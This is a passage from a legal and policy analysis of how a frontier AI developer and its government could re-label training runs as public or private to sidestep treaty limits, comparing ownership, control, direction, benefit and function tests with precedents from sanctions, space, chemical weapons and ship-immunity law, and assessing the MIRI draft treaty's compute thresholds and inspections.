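An international body could raise p, because it would not have to rely on the ministry's government for the facts. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier AI development can be verified and independently audited. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Given the numbers above, such a body would need the power to act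 on its findings as well as the right to inspect.

On the sponsorship route, the government whose consent Calder needs can refuse, accept only a few firms, or charge for its signature. Calder gains $80 million in the table, so it would pay at most that much. If the government also promises to vouch for the run to inspectors, and this cuts p from 0.2 to 0.05, Calder's expected penalty falls from $200 million to $50 million, and it would pay up to $230 million. The government might prefer a copy of the weights or a seat on Calder's board to money.

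How much choice a government has over which firms qualify depends partly on the legal instrument it uses. *Walking a Fine Line*, an article on how tax authorities draw lines, distinguishes general rules, adjudication, private letter rulings (advance answers to individual taxpayers) and licensing. A general rule would admit every firm that met its conditions, whereas a private ruling or licence would let officials pick individual firms, as the US Energy Department did with its reactor companies.

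Governments can already be this selective about AI. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes how the US government invoked export controls in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. Nobody sold an exemption in that case, but a government that can restrict one company's models could also give them special permission.

A sponsor can charge a high price only if Calder has no alternative. Pollman describes how, after litigation in the Netherlands, the file-sharing service Kazaa passed to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with no copyright law. If several governments offered sponsorship, Calder could likewise choose the cheapest, and the price would fall. But data centres are much harder to move than a file-sharing program, so a government that already hosts Calder's chips has some leverage.

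The routes differ less when the sponsor wants the model as much as the firm does. The sponsor then asks for little in return for its consent and has little reason to police the arrangement, so p again depends on other states.

### What the model leaves out

The abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010) mentions legal, business, professional, ethical and political constraints on arbitrage. In the formula, legal constraints fit into p and F, and business constraints mostly into C. The others are harder to quantify, although Fleischer thinks professional and ethical scruples do little to constrain deals in practice.

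Pollman adds public approval as a factor and gives the example of Uber, which kept its costs down by classing its drivers as non-employees. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence after a series of scandals, including its use of software to evade officials in other cities. Uber won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter term than usual and with more oversight. Its methods of avoiding regulation were only part of the trouble, so a firm in its position could hardly have predicted the consequences of using them.

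Calder might also lose commercial customers, since a foreign bank, for example, may not want software from a company that trains models for a ministry. If losing such customers cut Calder's profit by $80 million, sponsorship would no longer pay.

The formula also has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out how Calder's hundreds of employees might react. Some may refuse to work for a ministry, much as Google employees protested against Project Maven. If the project loses its best researchers, it may fail no matter how much money is left.

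Prestige and secrecy can each encourage or discourage a change of label. A government may want a national laboratory of its own even when a company could do the work more cheaply and outside the limit, while a young company may value the title of national laboratory for its own sake. A private firm provides cover, but it also has investors and former employees who talk, so a ministry that wants secrecy may prefer staff who have signed an official secrets act.

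Developers have options besides re-labelling and obeying. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) discusses "regulatory flight", in which organisations avoid developing a technology in strictly regulated regions, as well as organisations that never build the system at all. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) points out that as duties grow, firms also have reason to shift functions across organisational boundaries or push risk onto their customers. Calder, for example, could keep its label and hand only the last and largest stage of training to an exempt partner.

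## Legal tests that look past the label

How likely a court, regulator or treaty body is to recharacterise an arrangement depends on which facts it examines. It might look at who owns an organisation, who controls it, who directs a particular piece of work, who benefits from that work, or whether the work is a function of government. Many courts combine several of these tests. Each test requires different evidence, and a firm or ministry with good lawyers can prepare for any of them.

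### Share of ownership

The simplest test is share ownership. A treaty could classify a laboratory as public once states own half of it. An inspector would then need only the laboratory's share register and those of any companies listed in it. Calder could also apply the test to itself before starting an expensive training run.

US export controls contain a well-documented version of this test, although it is meant to catch affiliates of blacklisted organisations, whether public or private. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them with controlled American goods. For years the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those separately. BIS's *Expansion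 of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains the concern that listed companies could set up new foreign firms and keep buying through them. BIS had to publish rule after rule to add the new names.

The 50% rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign entity at least half owned by one or more listed organisations. Stakes held by different listed owners were added together. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives the example of a company that would be covered because a firm on the Entity List owns 30% of it and a firm on a separate list of military buyers owns 20%. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and were liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith.

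The obvious way to avoid a 50% ownership rule is to hold just under half. *OFAC's 50% Rule Challenges Compliance* describes a case under the Treasury Department's older 50% rule, on which BIS modelled its own. Russia's Rotenberg brothers, both under US sanctions, owned part of an arena alongside a Finnish firm. One brother sold his interest to a son who was not under sanctions, which brought the family's blocked share below 50%.

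Holding companies allow larger gaps between economic ownership and legal coverage. Suppose a listed company, A, owns 49% of company B and 40% of company C, and B owns the other 60% of C. A's economic share of C is 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40, or about 69%. Davis Polk points out that C still escapes the Treasury's rule. A's stake in B is below the threshold, so B's stake in C does not count, and A's direct 40% is too small on its own. But if A owns half of B and B owns half of C, the rule covers C even though A's economic share is only 25%. Davis Polk expected BIS to count ownership the same way.

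BIS anticipated some of this. It told exporters to investigate if a listed company held a significant minority stake in a customer or shared directors with it. BIS can still list a company below the threshold by name, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A lower threshold would make avoidance harder, but owners could still stay just under it, for example by holding 24% if the threshold were 25%. In an AI treaty, a lower threshold could also lead to a company being treated as a public body because a state pension fund had bought some of its shares.

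The government suspended the BIS rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company can again buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Treasury's rule still applies to the people and companies on its own sanctions list.

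A newer American rule uses location instead of a percentage. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips that go into data centres serving certain foreign companies. The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A 49% stake does not help a company avoid the rule, but moving the headquarters might.

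### Control

An owner with 49% of the shares can run a company if the other 51% is scattered among investors who rarely vote. A control test therefore covers voting rights, board appointments, vetoes and the power to dismiss the chief executive. Some of the evidence is in the company's articles and shareholder agreements, but the rest may be in side letters or unrecorded conversations.

The sanctions on the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska show how much evidence a careful regulator may want. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Deripaska along with En+, a holding company in which he held about 70%, and Rusal, an aluminium producer that En+ controlled. That December the U.S. Treasury (2018) told Congress it would lift the sanctions on the companies because Deripaska's stake in En+ was to fall to 44.95%.

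That stake would have passed a 50% test, but the Treasury asked for much more. Deripaska could vote no more than 35% of the shares, and a trust had to vote the rest of his stake with the majority of the other shareholders. Shareholders with family or professional ties to him gave their votes to an independent third party. Eight of the twelve directors had to be independent of him, and Treasury officials vetted them. En+ also agreed to provide monthly certifications and its board minutes, and to have its dealings with Deripaska audited. The Treasury could put the companies back on the list if they broke the agreement.

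En+ accepted all this because it badly needed to get off the list. A laboratory whose own government was content with its status would have no such reason to open its files.

People usually get round a control test by giving the formal rights to somebody friendly. In one case collected by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the sanctions, a sanctioned oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. In another, a company under sanctions for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new nominal owners, and continued its operations. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) says that the office looks beyond legal formalities to "underlying practical and economic realities". Its warning signs, none of them decisive alone, include a price that no unrelated buyer would have agreed to, a transfer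 to a relative or close associate, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and the previous owner's continued involvement.

Davis Polk objects that this approach erodes the clear line the 50% rule used to provide. Under the old reading, a company in which sanctioned people held less than half was not automatically blocked, even if they controlled it. Now an investor has to weigh all the circumstances, and many of the warning signs have innocent explanations. Wealthy people put assets in trust for their children for many reasons, and an owner who genuinely sells because of sanctions will naturally do so at about the time they are imposed. Davis Polk adds that OFAC has penalised firms that relied on legal advice based on its earlier guidance.

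The objection carries some weight for AI too. Calder would want to know whether a treaty applied to it before it spent $250 million on a training run, and it could not be certain from a list of warning signs. But the same uncertainty would discourage borderline schemes. A ministry that knows the threshold is 50% can safely buy 49%. If a former minister on the board and a state loan that the ministry could call in at any time might also count against it, it may decide that the arrangement is too risky.

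### Who directs the work and who benefits

A direction test examines a single project, using specifications, work orders and emails to establish who chose the training data, who approved the design and who could have stopped the run. Judging each project separately suits AI developers fairly well, because a company can train one model to a ministry's order and the next on its own account. A ministry on the outsourcing route can game the test by keeping its wishes vague and unwritten. A firm on the sponsorship route needs evidence that the ministry directed the project, so it may write a detailed specification itself and have the ministry sign it.

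Under a benefit test, an investigator would look at who receives the profits, who holds the weights and who may use the finished model. New York's abandoned transfer clause relied on one such fact, ownership of all the intellectual property rights. The parties can disguise a benefit by calling it a management fee, or delay it until after the investigation.

American payday lenders tested both ideas in the 2000s and 2010s. Payday loans are small, short-term and expensive, and many states cap what lenders may charge for them. Native American tribes have sovereign immunity, so a state generally can't sue a tribe, or a business that counts as an arm of the tribe, unless the tribe or Congress consents. Some lenders therefore partnered with tribes and claimed to share their immunity. This is close to Calder's sponsorship route, with a tribe in place of the ministry.

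*People v. Miami Nation Enterprises* began in 2007, when California's financial regulator brought a case against several online lenders. Companies belonging to two tribes, the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma and the Santee Sioux Nation in Nebraska, formally owned the lenders and on paper had the final say over loans. But there was evidence that Scott Tucker, who belonged to neither tribe, and his brother Blaine ran the operation from Kansas. The tribal companies received about 1% of the gross revenue, and the rest went to business costs and the Tuckers' side.

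Two lower courts found the lenders immune. In December 2016 the California Supreme Court reversed that result and set out five factors for deciding whether a business is an arm of a tribe:

- how the tribe created it
- whether the tribe intended it to share the immunity
- what purpose it serves, on paper and in practice
- how much control the tribe has over it
- how closely the finances of the tribe and the business are connected.

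The business must prove its case on the balance of these factors. The court held that the tribal companies had not done so on the existing record and sent the case back for the trial court to take more evidence. In a separate federal case, a jury convicted Scott Tucker of racketeering and other crimes in 2017, and he was sentenced to more than 16 years in prison.

An ownership test would have given the lenders immunity, since the tribes owned the companies outright. A control test that looked only at the contracts might have done the same. The tribes' 1% share was hard to reconcile with the claim that the business existed to support them. A judge could also check that figure, whereas finding out who really approved the loans depended on witnesses. If the tribes had received 30%, the case would have been much closer, and a lender with a large enough margin could probably have afforded it.

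### Whether the function is governmental

A function test depends on whether the work is the kind that governments do, such as policing or defence. The evidence includes the law or contract that authorises the work and how people use the result. A firm can game the test by describing commercial work in governmental terms. This is easy with a general-purpose AI model, which can serve a police force and a bank equally well.

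In October 2019, the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO Group, a privately owned Israeli company, in California. It alleged that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to send malicious code to about 1,400 devices to infect them with Pegasus, a program that can read a phone's messages, take screenshots and copy its contacts. NSO replied that only governments used Pegasus, and named Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico among its customers. It argued that it shared these governments' immunity from suit because it had acted as their agent in law enforcement, which is a function of the state.

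The trial judge rejected this argument in 2020 because NSO had not shown that the lawsuit would enforce a rule of law against a foreign state. On appeal, Judge Forrest (2021), in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies*, reached the same result more directly. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects a company only if it is an organ of a foreign state or if a foreign state owns most of it. NSO met neither condition, and a company that meets neither "cannot claim foreign sovereign immunity. Period." Its customers' use of its software could not make NSO part of a government.

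American courts had disagreed about this. In an earlier case, *Butters*, another appeals court had extended immunity to an American company that acted as a foreign state's agent, though Forrest doubted that its reasoning still held. NSO Group (2022) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether private agents of foreign governments could ever claim immunity under the older, judge-made law. In January 2023, the court declined to hear the case.

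NSO eventually lost the lawsuit, and a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge found that amount excessive, cut it to about $4 million, and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

If a foreign government had bought 51% of NSO before the events, the company would have met the act's definition of a foreign state. It could still have lost, because the act denies even states immunity for their commercial activities. Under a status test with no such exception, any firm could gain immunity by finding a government to buy a majority stake.

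American aviation law also uses a function test, combined with a statement by the government. A "public aircraft" is exempt from many civil safety rules, including the requirement for an airworthiness certificate. A contractor's aircraft can qualify while it performs a governmental function for an agency, such as firefighting or search and rescue, but not while it carries people or goods commercially.

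On 5 August 2008, a helicopter owned by the contractor Carson Helicopters was moving firefighters from a remote landing site in northern California for the US Forest Service. It hit trees just after take-off, and nine of the thirteen people on board died in the accident, known as Iron 44. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2010 that Carson had deliberately understated the helicopter's empty weight and altered a performance chart, so the pilots believed it could lift more than it could. The board also blamed insufficient oversight by the Forest Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. The Forest Service required its contractors to hold FAA certificates, while the FAA considered public flights the responsibility of the agency that ordered them. A former Carson vice-president later went to prison for fraud.

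In March 2011 the FAA announced that it would treat contractors' flights as civil unless the government agency concerned declared them public in writing. Under the procedure in a 2014 circular, the agency makes this declaration before the flights. A declaration cannot make a commercial flight public, because the limits in the statute still apply. But it settles in advance who is responsible for safety, so a contractor cannot wait until something goes wrong and then choose the more convenient status.

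A similar declaration would help against the sponsorship route. If the ministry had to claim a training run before it started, Calder could not later tell an inspector that the run had been the ministry's all along. The ministry would also have to put its name to a model that might later cause harm. But a declaration would not help against the outsourcing route, because there the government wants the run to look private and would not declare it.

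### One laboratory under five tests

Suppose Calder's home government owns 30% of the company. Private investors own the other 70% and choose the whole board. Defence contracts bring in 60% of Calder's revenue. Calder now plans to train a large general-purpose model and sell it to the ministry of defence and to banks.

| Test | Is Calder, or its training run, public? | What could reverse the answer |
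|---|---|---|
| Ownership, with a 50% threshold | No. The state's share is 30% | A state bank buys another 20% |
| Control | Not on paper, since private investors choose the board | Evidence that directors clear major decisions with the ministry, which could take away 60% of their revenue |
| Direction | Yes, if the ministry ordered and specified the run. No, if Calder planned it alone | A new contract under which the ministry buys only the finished model |
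| Benefit | Yes, if the test counts who uses Calder's work. No, if it counts who receives the profit | A different definition of benefit |
| Governmental function | Yes for a military version. Doubtful for the general-purpose model | A contract that describes the whole run as defence research |

The same accounts can support two answers about who benefits, depending on whether benefit means work received or profit. If Calder has revenue of $1 billion and pays out a profit of $100 million, the ministry receives $600 million worth of work. Private shareholders get $70 million of the profit and the state gets $30 million.

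Calder's lawyers would choose the test that suited them and support it with genuine documents. If the treaty bound public bodies, they would produce the share register and the list of directors. If it bound companies, they would produce the defence contracts.

A treaty's drafters might try to prevent this by counting Calder as public if it met any one of the tests. That would close much of the outsourcing route under a treaty that limited public bodies. But under a treaty that limited companies and exempted public bodies, the same definition would exempt Calder, and the drafters would do better to require it to meet all five tests. The California Supreme Court's method of weighing the factors together avoids both extremes, but Calder wouldn't know whether it counted as public until someone had weighed them.

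### Applying the tests between states

The test in the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, like the Council of Europe convention's rule on contractors, is whether an actor has official authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held in 2011 that a "public body" must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that majority state ownership does not by itself make a company one.

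Under either approach, Calder's 30% state shareholding would prove very little, and an accuser would have to show what the ministry had authorised or ordered. Domestic courts and regulators can often obtain such evidence because they can order a company to produce documents, question its managers under oath and punish it if it refuses. In June 2025, for example, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's money through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena.

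No international court has such powers over a state that has not agreed to them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent, so Calder's government could decline to appear if an AI treaty did not provide for a court. Other countries' domestic courts would be a poor substitute. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a case against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, because they had not shown that the court had jurisdiction. Another judge had earlier called the dispute "entirely foreign". *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that somebody had used Pegasus against the journalists at least 226 times.

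Secrecy is a further obstacle. The contracts that would show who directed Calder's work, and who benefits from it, are likely to be classified, and the accusing state may have secrets to protect too. WhatsApp had this problem in 2026, when it asked a judge to hold NSO in contempt for breaking a court order. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, for fear of helping spyware companies avoid detection. On 16 October the judge ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing, and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding the details. An intelligence agency that had learned about Calder's contracts from an informant would also have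 to choose between withholding details, which could weaken its case, and revealing them, which could endanger the informant's life.

The burden of proof matters a good deal when evidence is incomplete. Gaps counted against the lenders in the Miami Nation case, who had to prove that they belonged to the tribes, and against WhatsApp, which had to prove NSO's breach. If a treaty required the accuser to prove that Calder was public, Calder's government could usually win by withholding its files.

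Most treaties also leave each party to classify its own firms, at least to begin with. In the Deripaska case, the Treasury was judging companies it had sanctioned, and it had no interest in being lenient. The FAA is separate from the Forest Service and can question a declaration that looks wrong. But Calder's government would be deciding whether its own project broke its own promise. It could apply the ownership test and truthfully announce that private investors held 70% of the shares. Another party might apply the direction test and call Calder a state laboratory. Without a court or an agreed definition, neither government would have to accept the other's answer.

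## Treaty rules that apply whoever the owner is

A treaty can avoid this dispute if none of its rules depend on whether Calder is public. It would limit training runs directly and make each government responsible for every run in its country, including the government's own.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty of this kind, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task until doing so is safe. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later.

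### How the MIRI draft limits training

Under Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above certain thresholds, and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The first promise covers the party's own ministries, army and intelligence services. The second covers companies, universities and anyone else the party can regulate. If the ministry of science bought Calder, Calder's next run above the thresholds would fall under the first promise instead of the second, and would still break the treaty. Doing the run under a state contract would not avoid the limits either.

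| Size of the run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | More than 73 days |

The draft treaty lets anyone own AI chips, but a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip) has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A secret training run on 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at half their top speed. The limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, would be easier to break secretly, since the same chips could reach it in under eleven weeks.

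These thresholds are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the limit. A Calder run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be 200 times the limit.

The exceptions depend on the activity. The treaty's technical body may authorise larger runs, under its oversight, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. Either the United States or China can veto its decisions. The draft does not exclude national security or defence, unlike the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act.

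One weakness is the word "permit". If Calder trains an oversized model, its government could say that it neither ordered the run nor knew about it, and so did not permit it. Article I also obliges each party to prevent dangerous development, so a government that never checked would probably be in breach, but another state would have to show that the government had been negligent. The Outer Space Treaty is stricter on this point.

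### Private companies in outer space

In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that space activities "be carried out solely and exclusively by States" (United Nations, *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session*, 1962). The United States wanted to allow companies to take part. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) explains that the dispute was mostly about principle, because only a few governments could then afford to go into space.

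The Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private activity in space, and in return the United States accepted that a state would have to answer for whatever a company did there. Von der Dunk calls the compromise "private activity but public responsibility". Kolosov (1997), in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, lists the ban among three Soviet proposals that were left out of the UN's 1963 declaration on space.

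Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. The appropriate state must also authorise and continually supervise companies' activities in space. Under general international law, a state answers for a company's conduct only if that conduct is attributable to the state or the state failed to take due care. On the usual reading, Article VI makes a state answer for a company's space activities as it does for its own, so if a private company operated satellites and broke the treaty, its government could not defend itself by saying that the company was private and had acted without its knowledge.

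The treaty does not define "national activities", and lawyers have long disagreed about what the phrase means. Some think it means the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others would include only activities for which the state counts as a launching state. That definition may not cover a company that buys a satellite already in orbit, because the company's state may have had no part in the launch. Still others would include everything under a state's jurisdiction, whether because of where the work happens or who does it.

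On this last reading, two states can be responsible for the same activity, which would be useful in an AI treaty. If Calder were incorporated in one country and ran its chips in another, both governments would be responsible for the training run.

A more damaging interpretation would make ownership matter again. In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Jack Wright Nelson describes how Curtis Schmeichel and Steven Bartz read "national activities" as the activities of the state itself. States would still have to authorise and supervise companies, but they would not have to ensure that purely private activities conform to the treaty. Companies now account for about 70% of launches, so this gap would be large.

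Nelson expects the two readings to differ little in practice, since a state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, such as testing weapons on the Moon. That is probably right where the state obeys the treaty in good faith. But an undefined adjective has given lawyers an argument for treating private work differently, in an article meant to cover both state and private work. The safest wording for an AI treaty might combine MIRI's "any entity" with the Outer Space Treaty's direct responsibility, so that a government would be responsible for an illegal run even if it had not known about it.

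### Chemicals, quantities and factories

Space companies were rare in 1967, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with an already huge private chemical industry. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It could not simply ban every chemical useful for weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step.

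Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, may be testing gas masks. Five tonnes would be far too much for that purpose, whatever the director intended.

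The treaty also sets holding limits and declaration thresholds by quantity, and these are the same for state and private factories. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes sarin and mustard gas, for all permitted purposes combined. It must declare any factory that makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year. It must also declare any factory that produces more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

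The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, so it applies to companies through national law. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits the state from doing. Scher and colleagues cite the US law that does this, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, as a precedent for restricting private AI developers under a treaty.

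The MIRI draft uses FLOP where chemical weapons rules use tonnes, but FLOP are a less stable measure. A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, while better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, whoever carries it out.

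### Merchant ships that belong to a state

The law on state-owned ships once depended on ownership but later moved away from it. Courts had long treated foreign warships as immune from lawsuits and seizure. This caused little trouble while governments owned few cargo ships, but during and after the First World War they acquired whole merchant fleets. A government that lost a customer's cargo could claim immunity, while the private shipowners it competed with could be sued.

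The *Pesaro* was a merchant ship that the Italian government owned and operated. A cargo owner sued over a failure to deliver artificial silk shipped on it from Italy to New York. In 1921 a federal judge, Julian Mack, refused to treat the ship as immune. The State Department had advised that government merchant ships engaged in commerce should not have a warship's immunity. But in June 1926 the US Supreme Court held that the ship was immune. It reasoned that a government that runs ships to promote its people's trade or earn revenue is using them for a public purpose, just as it uses warships.

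The 1926 Brussels Convention, adopted two months earlier, gives state-owned and state-operated ships the same liabilities as private ships. It exempts warships, patrol vessels, hospital ships and other vessels that a state uses exclusively on "governmental and non-commercial service" when the claim arises. A navy supply ship would have kept its immunity under this test, but the *Pesaro* would have lost it because it was carrying silk for a paying customer.

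The convention took effect in 1937. The United States was not a party, but in 1952 its State Department adopted a similar distinction between governmental and commercial acts, and Congress put it into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976.

This precedent shows that governments can give up a privilege of ownership, but the United States took 26 years to do so after its Supreme Court upheld the privilege. The rule for ships also goes less far than the MIRI draft. Under it, a state laboratory that sold models to banks would be in the same position as Calder, but one that trained the same model for the army might be exempt. A test based on use is also easier to apply to ships than to models, because a court can ask whether a ship was carrying silk or ammunition on a particular voyage, while a general-purpose model can serve a bank and an army at the same time.

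### What inspectors have to check

Once the owner no longer matters, inspectors need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and how large each training run is, but they don't need Calder's share register or board minutes.

The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and to register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors oversee their destruction. Monitoring of new chips starts at the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. China's own chip industry is a partial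 exception.

Finding chips that a government has not declared is harder. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may soon be able to spread one large training run across many smaller sites, so even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

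Before starting a declared run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computing. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

The remaining danger is an undeclared run inside a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check for this. The operator records every job, and inspectors check the record by re-running some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

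At the speed assumed in the table above, 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so a data centre with 10,000 H100s could do it in 28 hours. Those chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out a forbidden run in that month. If a hidden run could continue for four months, even 1% of unexplained time would be enough to complete it.

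Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This method requires physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't have to read any code. Most of the other methods need years of research first.

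### When the site is military

The MIRI draft applies the same limits to an army data centre as to Calder's, but it doesn't require the same inspections. Under Article VII, the technical body adjusts its methods to how likely a site is to host AI work and how sensitive the site is for national security. At a sensitive site, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They concede that treating sites differently could damage the treaty if parties saw it as unfair.

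It could also revive the incentive to change labels. If military sites got lighter inspections, Calder might rent space on an army base, or persuade the ministry of defence to declare its data centre sensitive. The run would be just as illegal, but inspectors would be less likely to discover it, so the label would still reduce *p*, the chance of a penalty in the earlier formula.

The draft's one strong safeguard against this is to require owners to switch off any chips about which the technical body can't get enough assurance, and to have inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. A government therefore couldn't keep its chips running if its secrecy prevented that assurance. How well the rule works depends on whether the United States and China let the technical body apply it to them, since each can veto the body's decisions.

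The United States and China could also each veto challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to sites where another party suspects cheating. Article X of the MIRI draft requires the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists only of those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. That is a better model for military sites, though no state used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by relying on each side's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom parties must protect and offer asylum.

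Even if an inspection goes ahead, the site's operators may have time to hide evidence. The host state has 24 hours to open the site, during which other parties may search the people and vehicles that leave. Moving thousands of chips in that time would be conspicuous, but the operators could stop a training run in minutes and send the model's weights out over a cable or carry them out on a few disks.

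Chemical weapons inspectors accept limits on what they see at sensitive sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access", the host may cover up equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. An inspector looking for nerve agent can often work without the computers, for example by taking samples. But an inspector at a data centre is there mainly to find out what the computers are doing.

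Even an army that lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training data, some of it classified. A foreign inspector would also check the code for unapproved methods. The draft lets staff review the data on site and forbids inspectors to take any away, but they could still remember what they read. If the army withheld the data, the technical body could refuse to allow the training run.

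### Changing the purpose instead of the owner

Even if a treaty's rules apply whoever the owner is, developers can still re-label what they are doing. Any exception for a good purpose gives them a reason to claim that purpose.

Suppose Calder asks to train a medical model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit. It sends the technical body patient records and scans, along with a much larger collection of books, websites and computer code. Calder can truthfully say that a model that advises doctors has to understand ordinary language. It can also expect the model to write software and answer legal questions. Even if Calder's stated purpose is honest, the model would still have the general abilities that the treaty was meant to limit.

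The rule on types and quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention would help. The technical body could compare the size of the training run with what similar medical models have needed, and ask why so much of the data has nothing to do with medicine. It could also approve a narrower model that reads scans but cannot hold a conversation. This would be harder than checking a quantity of sarin, because nobody can say exactly how much general knowledge a medical model needs.

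Article II of the MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. Calder could not defend a secret run by producing an old plan for a weather model. This is harsh on a developer that exceeds the limit by mistake, but nobody has to prove intent, which was hard to do in cases such as Biopreparat's.

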